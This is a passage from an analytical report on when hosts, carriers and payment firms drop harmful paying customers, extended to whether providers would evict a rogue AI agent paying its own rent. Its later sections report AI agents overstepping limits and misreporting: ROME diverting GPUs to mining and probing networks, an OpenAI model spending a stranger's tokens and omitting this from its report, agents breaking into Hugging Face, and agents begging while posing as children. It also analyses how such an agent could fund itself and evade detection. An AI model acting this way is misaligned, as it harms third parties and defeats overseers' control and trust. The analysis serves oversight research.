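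Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, from advertisers it would have to block. It could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. It decided to do so only where lawmakers required it, even though its own analysis in Taiwan found that unverified advertisers produced twice as many problematic ads as verified ones. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of revenue now came from advertisers Meta considered verified. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had covered more than 90 percent by 2025, so a competitor could evidently bear the cost.

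Carriers had a similar argument about spam. Spamhaus accused the carrier MCI of hosting spam gangs. Internet News' *Spamhaus Accuses MCI of Hosting Spam Gangs* points out that MCI also sold capacity wholesale to smaller companies, so some of the spammers may have been its customers' customers. Morrow (2004), defending MCI on the network engineers' mailing list, said that each time it started disconnecting a known spammer, the spammer returned through another of its customers.

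Jeffrey Race replied that this happened only to companies that did nothing to stop repeat sign-ups, and that the failure proved MCI's managers had decided to profit from spam. Another NANOG participant thought he had missed the point, because MCI served so many smaller networks that it could not control who signed up with them.

Race was right that MCI could have learned more. Spamhaus had started a register of known spammers in October 2000, partly so that providers could screen new customers, according to O'Reilly's *Spamhaus Takes on Sue You Net*. Race (2004) proposed that carriers require every reseller to know its customers' true identities. The proposal also included penalties for spam, rising from $500 to $50,000, and a database shared by all carriers. But a carrier that adopted these rules alone might have lost its resellers to competitors. It is therefore hard to tell whether MCI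 wanted to stay ignorant or thought that learning more would be expensive and achieve little.

### How far the cases apply to servers

Meta can see the text and pictures of every ad, the page the ad leads to, and complaints from users who saw it. A server host sees payments, power use, network traffic and any complaints it receives, but often not what the customer is running. A host therefore has less reason to feel responsible than Meta did, but it can also keep abusive customers without ever making a decision to keep them.

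Weak evidence is a bigger problem when a host requires more proof. If half of all complaints about its customers are right, a complaint alone makes the host 50 percent sure. That is enough to remove an unpaid account but far below the 95 percent needed to remove a paying one. The host would have to inspect the server to be more certain, and it may have promised customers not to.

The carriers that signed pink contracts are probably the closest comparison to cloud providers, since they also rented out capacity and knew little about how customers used it. They learned about the spam only from complaints or from the spammers. PSINet and AT&T gave up the contracts once they became public, which suggests that they valued their reputations more than the income.

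All these cases became public against the seller's wishes. Someone leaked the pink contracts and Meta's documents, and police seized MaxiDed's records. Without a leak or a lawsuit, the public can't tell a seller that quietly tolerates abusive customers from one that quietly removes them. The cases show that some companies knowingly kept harmful customers who paid, but we can't estimate from them how many others do. The companies that get caught may be unusually tolerant, or just unusually large and closely watched.

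MaxiDed's records are a partial exception, because they include both the servers that ordinary providers shut down and the ones they left running. But the records don't show what the providers knew, how many complaints they received, or whether they would have acted faster if the customer had stopped paying.

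## Paying customers who were cut off

PSINet and AT&T dropped paying spammers only after outsiders exposed the contracts. According to Premise 3, this is typical, and a seller gives up a harmful paying customer once the harm starts to hurt the seller too. To test that claim, we need to know what happened just before each cut-off, how much income the seller gave up, and how long it had waited. Some sellers acted after pressure from business partners, some after public pressure, and at least one under a policy of its own.

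### A host loses its carriers

McColo was a server host in San Jose, California. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), its customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images, and the controllers of several large botnets, and complaints about them achieved nothing. McColo was as tolerant as a bulletproof host, but it was itself a paying customer of two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, which provided its internet connection.

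Brian Krebs, a reporter at The Washington Post, spent four months collecting evidence about McColo from security companies (Claburn, 2008, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*). On Monday, November 10, 2008, the Post took the evidence to McColo's two carriers. Hurricane Electric's marketing director said the company looked into it, saw the size of the problem and ended all its connections to McColo "within the hour", according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. By Tuesday afternoon McColo was offline.

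Spam fell immediately because six major botnets lost contact with the machines that controlled them. Claburn reports a drop from 30.1 spam messages a second in the previous month to 11.9, or about 60 percent. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reports that the security company IronPort measured a drop of just over 40 percent. Clayton studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that the size of the drop depended on how it was measured. The provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day afterward.

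On November 15, McColo found a reseller that connected it to a third carrier, Telia, and the botnets began sending spam again. Telia canceled the connection within hours, Spamhaus reports. But Clayton, citing a Google report from March 2009, says the fall in spam was temporary, so spam had recovered at least partly within about four months.

It is hard to tell whether the carriers cut off McColo because of the evidence Krebs gave them or because of the story he was about to publish. The evidence would have taken them months to collect, so with it they could check the customer with almost no effort. The story was to run in a national newspaper, which made keeping McColo much riskier. Hurricane Electric's account suggests that it hadn't known the scale of the problem, but security researchers had been studying McColo for a long time, and a carrier that wanted to know could have asked them.

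### Card networks and the banks of counterfeit sellers

Much of the spam of that period advertised counterfeit drugs, watches and software, and the sellers needed a way to accept credit cards. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, bought goods from the stores behind them, and traced 76 purchases to the banks that took the payments. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

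Levchenko and colleagues concluded that banks were a better target than hosts. A seller who lost a server could get another on demand, and bulletproof hosting started at about $30 a month. A merchant account, which lets a seller accept cards, was much harder to replace. Even intermediaries that specialized in risky sellers took at least five days to open one, and few banks would knowingly deal with such sellers.

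Visa and Mastercard can pressure these banks because the card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. Krebs on Security (2012) describes the complaint procedure. When a card network receives a complaint, it notifies the merchant's bank and warns of possible fines. The bank investigates and can contest the complaint. Otherwise, it must prevent further sales of that kind or pay rising fines. The bank can therefore lose money when a merchant harms an outsider, such as the owner of a counterfeited brand.

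McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured what happened when brand owners began to use the procedure in earnest. Over two years, they made 429 successful purchases from 40 sales programs, 25 for drugs and 15 for software, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The banks and payment processors gave up good income. An ordinary shop could pay under 2 percent of its sales in processing fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 percent or more. On sales of $1 million a month, the high-risk seller would pay at least $100,000 and the ordinary shop under $20,000. Payment companies also commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The same seller would have $300,000 to $600,000 held at any time, and could lose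 all of it if the account closed.

Most of the sellers moved to another bank. Of 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint, 5 were replaced by another account at the same bank and 33 by an account at a different bank. In the other 10 cases, or 21 percent, McCoy and colleagues could not buy from the program again. The share was nearly as high, at 18 percent, among the 185 accounts that disappeared without a known complaint, so complaints put few sellers out of business.

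Software was an exception. One large manufacturer complained about every program that sold its products, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. The researchers found no successor for 6 of the 16 software accounts that disappeared after complaints. The sample is small, but a participant on a Russian-language forum also wrote that all the counterfeit software programs had closed.

Two software programs kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. B+S Card Service and Wirecard went on processing their payments despite several complaints. McCoy and colleagues believe this was because only a brand's owner had standing to complain, and this manufacturer no longer had it. The case is close to a controlled test of premise 3, because the banks had good reason to suspect that their customers were still selling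 counterfeits but no longer faced an immediate risk of a fine.

The card networks did much less for consumers than for brand owners. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down scammers and had a "strikingly permissive relationship" with companies accused of fraud. Unlike a person who lost $80 to a scam, brand owners had lawyers, money for test purchases, and agreements with the payment companies that a White House office had helped negotiate.

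### Parler and Kiwi Farms

Public pressure works differently, because nobody can fine the provider for ignoring it. The social network Parler, which was popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend service the following night. AWS said it was doing so because Parler could not or would not remove posts inciting violence. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks from mid-November.

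AWS kept serving Parler for about eight weeks after first warning it about violent posts, then suspended it with little more than a day's notice. In between, the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol had made those posts look far more dangerous, Apple and Google had removed Parler from their app stores, and some Amazon employees were demanding that AWS act. Parler sued, claiming among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host.

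Parler's business mattered little to AWS, which had revenue of about $45 billion in 2020. Even a customer paying $1 million a month would have accounted for less than 0.03 percent of that.

Cloudflare protects websites against denial-of-service attacks. The sites it protected included Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment of individuals, many of them transgender. In August 2022 the streamer Clara Sorrenti, one of the forum's targets, led a campaign for Cloudflare to drop the site. Cloudflare publicly refused in principle on August 31, then blocked Kiwi Farms on September 3.

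Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that threats on Kiwi Farms had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an immediate threat to human life, and that the police could not act quickly enough. He denied that the campaign was the direct reason for the cutoff, although he thought it had made the forum's users more aggressive. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits the view that Cloudflare gave in to pressure. It is unclear what Kiwi Farms paid, if anything, since Cloudflare also has free plans.

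In its August 31 statement, Cloudflare made the usual case against such removals. It argued that a company supplying basic internet services should not cut off customers for what they say, just as a telephone company doesn't disconnect people for offensive conversations. It added that after it dropped two extremist websites in earlier years, authoritarian governments made more demands that it drop human rights organizations. A provider that removes one customer under pressure can thus expect more pressure to remove others, an effect it would miss by considering each customer's account separately.

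Removal can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. When AWS cut off Parler, millions of users lost the service, most of whom had presumably never incited violence. But AWS was enforcing terms that Parler had accepted, which forbade content that incited violence. The case for neutrality is strongest when the harm consists of speech. When a customer uses a server to break into other people's computers, the provider can recognize the damage without judging anyone's opinions.

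### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system had reportedly been running since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day. On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025).

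Microsoft (2025) had said in May that earlier internal and external reviews, including interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says this was partly because "those who knew most told the least".

After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the review was guided by the principles that the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and doesn't read customers' content in such an investigation. The reviewers therefore relied on Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and emails. These supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper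 because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. But Microsoft had the business records all along, so besides lacking access to some information, it had lacked a strong enough reason to examine those records.

Pressure also came from inside the company. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). But in December, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights checks. Microsoft also faced legal risk because the servers were in Europe, which IHRB notes exposed it to regulators there.

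The income at stake is unknown. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* mentions leaked documents that refer to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing this data would bring in $230,000 a month, or about $2.8 million a year. The AI services would add to this, but the total was probably tiny for Microsoft. Losing the ministry's other business would have cost more.

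In June 2026 Microsoft was still supplying the Israeli government with software, cloud and AI services, according to CTech. A month earlier, the digital rights group EFF and four other organizations had urged Microsoft to suspend more of its business relationships. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that the ministry was expected to seek renewal of key contracts on a smaller scale, and that Israel had moved some defense systems to Amazon and Google.

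The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays a claim that up to 8,000 terabytes of data was moved out of the Dutch data center soon after The Guardian's first report, possibly to AWS. If so, Microsoft disabled storage that the unit had already largely emptied. The seven weeks between the report and Microsoft's decision gave the unit time to move its data.

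Smith introduced the decision by telling employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to sell. Lawfare describes a wider change in which private companies have "kill switches" over states' surveillance programs. Microsoft judged the matter under its own terms of service, without involving a court or seeing the recordings. People who approve of this decision might still worry that a provider could use the same power to disable a hospital or an election office over a disputed breach. A partial cut-off reduces that danger because the customer keeps services unrelated to the breach.

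### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, already refused to sell to customers in certain countries, including China, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route by excluding any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, wherever it operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the rule took effect immediately and called it the first such change by a major US AI company.

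Anthropic's block on sales to Chinese firms involves access to AI models rather than rented servers, but it has the only published estimate of lost revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the cost would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year. If the estimate is annual, a loss of $200 million would be about 4 percent of revenue, roughly 27 times the share that Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers was supposed to put at risk.

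Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. These companies' use of Claude could therefore end up serving China's military. Anthropic also feared that they would build competing products through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation would harm Anthropic, so the decision was partly self-interested. But the rule also covers companies that don't develop AI, and fear of competitors can't explain why Anthropic turned those away.

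The decision may have brought political benefits. In a later statement about its dealings with the US Department of War, Anthropic cited the loss of "several hundred million dollars in revenue" as an example of acting against its short-term interest. Being able to say this helps a company that wants government contracts. The decision may also have cost less than that, because if Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, it could sell the freed computing capacity to other customers.

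### Triggers, delays and income

The table counts the delay from the first documented warning or complaint to the seller. The abuse itself had often gone on much longer.

| Seller and customer | What came just before | Income at stake | Delay | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, McColo, 2008 | Reporter's evidence | Unknown | About a day | Full |
| Telia, McColo, 2008 | Return of a host already in the news | Unknown | Hours after reconnection | Full |
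| Banks, counterfeit sellers, 2011–12 | Complaints backed by fines | Fees of up to 10% of sales or more | Usually under 30 days | Full, but most sellers found another bank |
| AWS, Parler, 2021 | Capitol attack and public pressure | Probably under 0.03% of AWS's revenue | About eight weeks | Full |
| Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Campaign and escalating threats | Unknown, possibly nothing | Weeks, with a reversal in three days | Full |
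| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Press report and staff protests | Unknown, probably tiny for Microsoft | 50 days | Part |
| Anthropic, Chinese-controlled companies, 2025 | Own policy | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | No warning published | Full |

The delays are short compared with how long some of the abuse lasted. Unit 8200's system had reportedly run for about three years before Microsoft cut it off, and only the last seven weeks came after The Guardian's report. Most of the time passed before anyone the provider had to listen to had complained. McColo's carriers acted quickly partly because Krebs had already spent four months investigating the company.

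### Whether the harm had to reach the seller

Premise 3 can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a provider tolerates a paying abuser until the abuse has cost it money. None of the publicly pressured companies in the table is known to have lost money before it acted. Microsoft hadn't paid a fine, and McColo's carriers acted too soon after the Post's story to have lost customers over it. The strict reading is therefore too pessimistic about providers.

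The looser form of the premise is that a provider acts when it expects the abuse to cost it money. This fits the banks very well, and McColo's carriers, AWS and Microsoft reasonably well. But it is much harder to refute, because almost any public controversy might cost a company money, and a determined skeptic can always attribute a decision to fear for its reputation. The premise is testable only if we compare the loss a provider could plausibly have expected with the revenue it gave up. For Parler, that comparison doesn't settle much. AWS had little revenue to lose, so even modest damage to its reputation would have outweighed it, but a company acting on principle would also have given up little by making the same decision.

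Kiwi Farms is a possible exception, if one accepts Prince's account that Cloudflare acted because somebody might die. Anthropic's rule is a better exception, because the company announced a large loss without a reported boycott or staff revolt, and part of its stated motive was harm to others. SourceHut's ban on cryptocurrency projects and Hetzner's removal of validators also came without any reported threat to the company, though both involved less money. Some providers therefore give up paying customers for reasons other than harm to themselves. In these last three cases, however, the company objected to a whole category of customer that it could define in advance, rather than discovering and removing an individual abuser whom nobody had complained about. Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce than a ban on spam because Anthropic can ask a company who owns it, while a host has to find the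 spammers itself.

### Why famous cases mislead

Publicity appears in so many of these cases partly because press coverage is one of the main ways outsiders learn about them. Suppose providers remove 1,000 paying customers in a year, and ten of those removals, or 1 percent, follow press coverage. Those ten are publicly known. If lawsuits or leaks reveal five of the other 990, outsiders know of 15 cases, and two-thirds of them involved the press.

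The early shutdowns in MaxiDed's records suggest that providers often remove abusive customers quietly, since ordinary providers apparently acted without being prompted by press coverage. But those servers were cheap, so the shutdowns are weaker evidence of how a provider would treat a customer who rents a large number of GPUs.

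## A rogue AI agent as a paying customer

Premise 4 is that a rogue AI agent paying full price would resemble the paying customers whom providers tolerated. How closely it would resemble them depends on where its money comes from, how it pays, what it runs, who complains about it, and how much the provider can find out. There is little direct evidence, because in the recorded cases of AI agents misusing computing, somebody else paid the bill.

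### ROME and its developers' GPUs

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an AI agent called ROME to write software and carry out other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, which led to an urgent meeting early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

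The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when ROME was running tools and code. The agent had diverted some of the team's GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, although no task called for either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team then tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training.

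The developers paid for the computing that ROME diverted, so the case resembles a hijacked account. The firewall alerted people who wanted the mining to stop. If a rogue agent had rented the servers itself, an alert to the account holder would have gone to the agent.

### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practice running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how, on May 9, 2026, an account calling itself "a friendly AI agent" asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. The agent's operator had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

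The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each and other equipment, then kept rerunning its setup template, which duplicated everything. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

About a day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, and the operator stopped the agent. AWS later accepted $1,894. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, cautions that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders can't check.

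If the figures are right, AWS collected 29 percent of the bill. A provider with idle machines breaks even on the illustrative GPU server from earlier sections by collecting 11 percent, so AWS may well have made money even after the discount.

AWS sold the agent everything it asked for, which fits premise 4. But the agent wasn't rogue, because it had an operator who could stop it and eventually did. AWS also had no obvious reason to think anything was wrong. DN42's volunteers did object, and they banned the agent from their network.

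InfoQ describes a second AWS customer, a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in one day. In both cases the customer learned of the problem from a card charge, because AWS's billing data can lag by a day. Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee, thought AWS should make billing nearly immediate. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, emphasized controls that customers can set themselves, such as blocking expensive servers. These controls help a customer who has lost control of an agent, but not when the agent is itself the customer, because the agent would then be the one setting them.

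### Newer cases

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a cryptocurrency app running on a test version of Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had no tokens for the test network's fees, so it spent tokens from someone else's wallet without permission and left this out of its final report. The tokens had little real-world value. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on its servers without paying for the capacity.

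Some attackers also build agents that run at other people's expense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one that could take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, including installing cryptocurrency miners. It ran on hijacked AI models, so the victims paid for its processing. Symantec captured its instructions with a decoy that did not carry them out. The agent was not rogue in the strict sense because it had human operators.

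On iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, agents have to fund themselves. Newmoney, a Greek news site, reports that the platform has about 80,000 active agents, each with a balance of tokens that pays for its computing. According to SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, an agent whose tokens run out pauses until someone adds more. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that such agents have begged strangers for $20, sometimes while pretending to be children. But the company that owns iLands can presumably switch the agents off, so they aren't rogue.

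| Case | What the agent used | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported in 2025 | Its developers' GPUs | The developers |
| DN42, May 2026 | AWS servers | The operator, after a discount from AWS |
| OpenAI research model, June 2026 | Tokens in a stranger's wallet | The wallet's owner |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face |
| Attack agent that Symantec captured, summer 2026 | Hijacked AI models | The victims |
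| iLands agents, since July 2026 | The platform's computing | Users and the agents' customers |

There is no known case of a rogue agent renting servers with its own money. An agent that did so and paid on time would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### Whether an agent could earn its rent

Renting a server with eight H100 chips costs about $26,000 a month at Nebius' October 2026 price and about $8,000 at the cheapest hosts. A smaller model that fits on one of the cheapest GPUs would cost about $1,000 a month to run.

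The few agents that have tried to earn money lawfully have made far less than this. Pip, an iLands agent, emailed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for small paid jobs. According to Newmoney, it then received $20 for one job and $50 for describing what it is like to be an AI agent. Newmoney says another user paid the $50, while SMARTmania says Shevlin did. The total of $70 would rent the Nebius server for just under two hours. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền* describes an unverified test in which an agent won about $6 in two online contests, enough to rent the server for ten minutes.

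Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of a company that an AI runs with a $100 budget and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. The company had earned nothing by its second day. According to the log, a similar AI-run business still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

These experiments are tiny, and a capable agent that did paid programming work might earn much more. But on this evidence, an agent that could pay full price today would probably get the money from a human sponsor, fraud or theft. The source matters to the provider mainly if the money might be taken back. A sponsor's card works like any other customer's. The proceeds of a fraud may also reach the provider as a valid payment, and then only the fraud's victims lose money.

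### Sellers that want agents as customers

Renting a server has usually required a person to open an account and supply a card. The human founder of Running Unattended did both because, according to the company's log, an AI legally can't do some of the banking steps. Several companies are now trying to remove this obstacle for lawful agents.

Their main tool is x402, a payment protocol named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that web designers defined decades ago but hardly ever used. inference.sh, which sells access to AI models, explains how a purchase works:

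1. The agent requests a service.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, a price and payment details.
3. The agent pays.
4. The agent repeats the request with proof of payment.
5. The server checks the proof and delivers the result.

The company advertises this as "No accounts. No API keys. No pre-registration." An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. In *x402*, GPU-Bridge makes a similar pitch for GPU computing and complains that existing services assume a human will open the account and watch the bill.

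The protocol's backers also include AWS, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard, which support the x402 Foundation, according to xmcp's *When your agent has to pay*. Their support means that the largest cloud providers expect software agents to become a market, so they have a commercial reason not to treat every autonomous customer as a threat. It doesn't mean that AWS rents out servers without an account.

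Not all agent payments are anonymous. In *The Agent Economy*, Valentin distinguishes x402 from AP2, which is for payments that a human has authorized, and ACP, which is for online shopping. AP2 gives the seller evidence that a person approved the purchase. However, Valentin warns that an authorization with a valid signature can still fail to match anyone's real intent, for example if someone has tricked the agent.

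The amounts paid through x402 are still small. Edge & Node's *Pay per request* reports over 35 million x402 payments worth $10 million on Solana, one of the networks that carry it. The average payment was about 29 cents, and the total would rent about 32 of the $36-an-hour GPU servers for a year.

At least one developer wants agents to support themselves entirely. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes Conway, an open-source program by Sigil Wen that gives an AI model a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent can then rent computing power, buy domain names and pay for its own model without a person approving each step. If its owner abandoned it, the agent might become rogue under this report's definition without changing its behavior, and the provider would see the same payments as before.

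Cryptocurrency also makes the provider's income safer. A bank can reverse a card payment, but once an agent sends money on a blockchain, "there is no undo button" (Wu 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*). A provider that accepts cryptocurrency therefore has less reason to fear a chargeback from the victim of a theft, although a court could still order it to return the money. This removes one of the main reasons providers had to look for users of stolen cards.

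A seller that charges per request can easily refuse a customer by declining the next request, with no refund or remaining contract to argue about. Identifying the customer is hard, though, because the seller may know only the wallet that paid. A host that rents out a whole server is in a better position because it knows which machine the customer is using and can switch it off without knowing who the customer is.

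### What a provider can know

Mining on a cloud server stands out because few honest customers do it, but many rent GPUs to run language models. A rogue agent's server would show steady GPU use, regular payments and a lot of web traffic, much like the server of a small company with a chatbot. The steady use is also profitable for a provider that charges by usage, whereas a miner's steady use of a flat-rate account is not.

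Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers running AI models, and one of those customers is a rogue agent. If the provider's monitoring software flags every rogue agent but also 1 percent of ordinary customers, it would flag about 101 customers, 100 of them innocent. If the provider earned a margin of $32 an hour on each and removed them all, it would give up more than $3,200 an hour to get rid of one rogue agent. By contrast, in the earlier example of mining on metered accounts, 87 percent of the flagged accounts were compromised.

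Examining each of the 101 customers more closely would help only if the provider had enough information about them. OpenAI took three months to discover that its own research model had spent a stranger's tokens, even though it had logs of the model's reasoning. A provider that has promised not to read its customers' data would have much less evidence.

Complaints are the other main source of information. If an agent attacks other computers from its server, victims can trace the attack to the host's IP addresses and report it. If the agent defrauds people through email or social media accounts, the victims will usually complain to the companies that run those services rather than to the host. People who received unwanted messages from iLands agents could see which platform the messages came from, but would have had no reason to know which data center ran the agents.

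The provider is therefore most likely to learn that a customer is a rogue agent from someone who already knows. The developer that lost the model might trace the copy, or a government agency might identify the server during an investigation. The informant would have to convince the provider that a particular machine hosted the agent, and perhaps that nobody responsible controlled it, which is harder to prove. Wu notes that existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but that assigning it is difficult when an anonymous developer runs one on decentralized infrastructure.

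### Which earlier customer it resembles

A provider would have the same reason to remove an agent that paid with a stolen card as it had to remove the miners who did so. An agent that attacked other networks from its own server would be more like the botnet controllers at McColo. It would draw complaints and could get the host's addresses blocked, but the host might still keep it until a journalist or a carrier intervened.

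If a rogue agent commits fraud elsewhere but makes valid payments to its host, the best comparisons are MaxiDed's customers and Meta's scam advertisers. Most of the ordinary providers behind MaxiDed probably didn't know what they were hosting, and the agent's host probably wouldn't either.

An agent that earned its money honestly and harmed nobody would not resemble any of the abusive customers. The nearest precedent is the Hetzner customers who ran Solana validators. They paid and did no reported harm to outsiders, but still lost their servers because Hetzner objected to that use. However, Hetzner could find the validators, and its written policy already prohibited them.

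Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for an agent that the provider has not identified. Once the provider has identified the agent, the comparison with these earlier customers is weaker, because none of them could plausibly have taken over the provider's own systems, and none was likely to alarm a government as much.

### Why a provider might act firmly

A rogue agent is a threat to the provider that hosts it. ROME probed its developers' internal network during training, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. A provider that knowingly kept such an agent as a customer would be renting it a machine inside its own data center, and even a company that cared only about money might decide that $32 an hour was not worth the risk.

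A rogue AI agent's payments may not last. If the money is stolen, a bank may reverse the payments, or investigators may trace them to the provider. If other customers are waiting, the provider can cut off the agent, rent the server to one of them, and lose almost nothing.

Governments would probably contact the provider as well. Once an official has told a provider that one of its servers is hosting a rogue AI system, the provider can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and it would have trouble explaining any delay to its other customers. Hurricane Electric cut off McColo within an hour, even though McColo only hosted spammers and other criminals.

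Removing a rogue agent also has fewer drawbacks for a provider than removing a human customer. Parler sued AWS after AWS suspended it, but an AI system can't sue in its own name, although there may be a human account holder who could. Some people might feel sorry for the agent, as someone paid Pip $50 to describe its existence. But a provider would probably face much less criticism for stopping an escaped AI than for taking a social network offline.

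### Why it might hold back

The provider might doubt a complaint that a customer is a rogue AI agent. The DN42 agent looked out of control to the people it was bothering, but it had an operator. A business whose automated systems behave badly may also look rogue from outside, and a competitor could even falsely accuse the business to get it shut down.

Cloud providers have even less incentive to act against a rogue agent that pays because they fear cutting off lawful agents. The large providers lost hardly any honest customers when they banned cryptocurrency mining, but a ban on autonomous agents would exclude a market they are helping to build. They could instead ban only agents that have no responsible operator, though they would then have to identify them.

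The harm might also fall entirely on people other than the host. An agent that runs investment scams costs its host nothing as long as the victims never trace it to the host. If the host has idle GPUs, as more hosts did by late 2026, the agent's rent is almost all profit. Decentralized markets may be especially short of customers. Wu reports that io.net, a network that rents out other people's GPUs, lists 327,000 devices, of which roughly 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The larger figure includes old registrations and fake devices from 2024, so it overstates the surplus.

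Finally, a provider might decide that removing the agent is pointless because it would move to another host, as Hetzner's validators did. This excuse is weaker for keeping a rogue agent than for keeping a miner, because even a short interruption might give the authorities time to alert other hosts. But the provider that acts first isn't paid for giving them that time.

### Changing one fact at a time

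The decision rule can show which of these considerations matter most. Consider the same $36 GPU server, with $4 of running costs and a $500 review spread over 1,000 hours. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the customer is a rogue agent. If it is, there is a 1 percent chance that it will cause the provider a $10 million loss within those 1,000 hours, for example by breaking into other customers' machines. The expected loss is $100 an hour for a confirmed rogue agent and $5 an hour for a suspected one. All these numbers are illustrative.

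| Version | Expected harm to the provider per hour | Removal pays above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full, suspected, idle capacity, no complaints | $5 | $32.50 | Keep |
| Same, but never pays | $5 | Any harm, or none | Remove |
| Same, but officially identified | $100 | $32.50 | Remove |
| Same, but capacity sold out | $5 | $0.50 | Remove |
| Same, but outsiders complain of attacks | About $39 | $32.50 | Remove, narrowly |

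If a rogue agent uses a free tier, the provider saves money by removing it whether or not it is rogue, so the provider doesn't have to settle the difficult question of what the customer is. Free offers are also too small for such an agent. The $200 that AWS gives new customers in 2026 would cover less than six hours at $36 an hour. The agent would therefore need a constant supply of new accounts, which providers already look for because cryptocurrency miners do this.

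A provider with idle machines gains by removing a customer once it is at least 32.5 percent sure that the customer is a rogue AI agent. An anonymous email probably wouldn't make it that sure, but a credible warning from the model's developer or a government might. The source of the warning therefore matters a great deal, and the caller in the forum discussion that prompted the argument was only an outsider.

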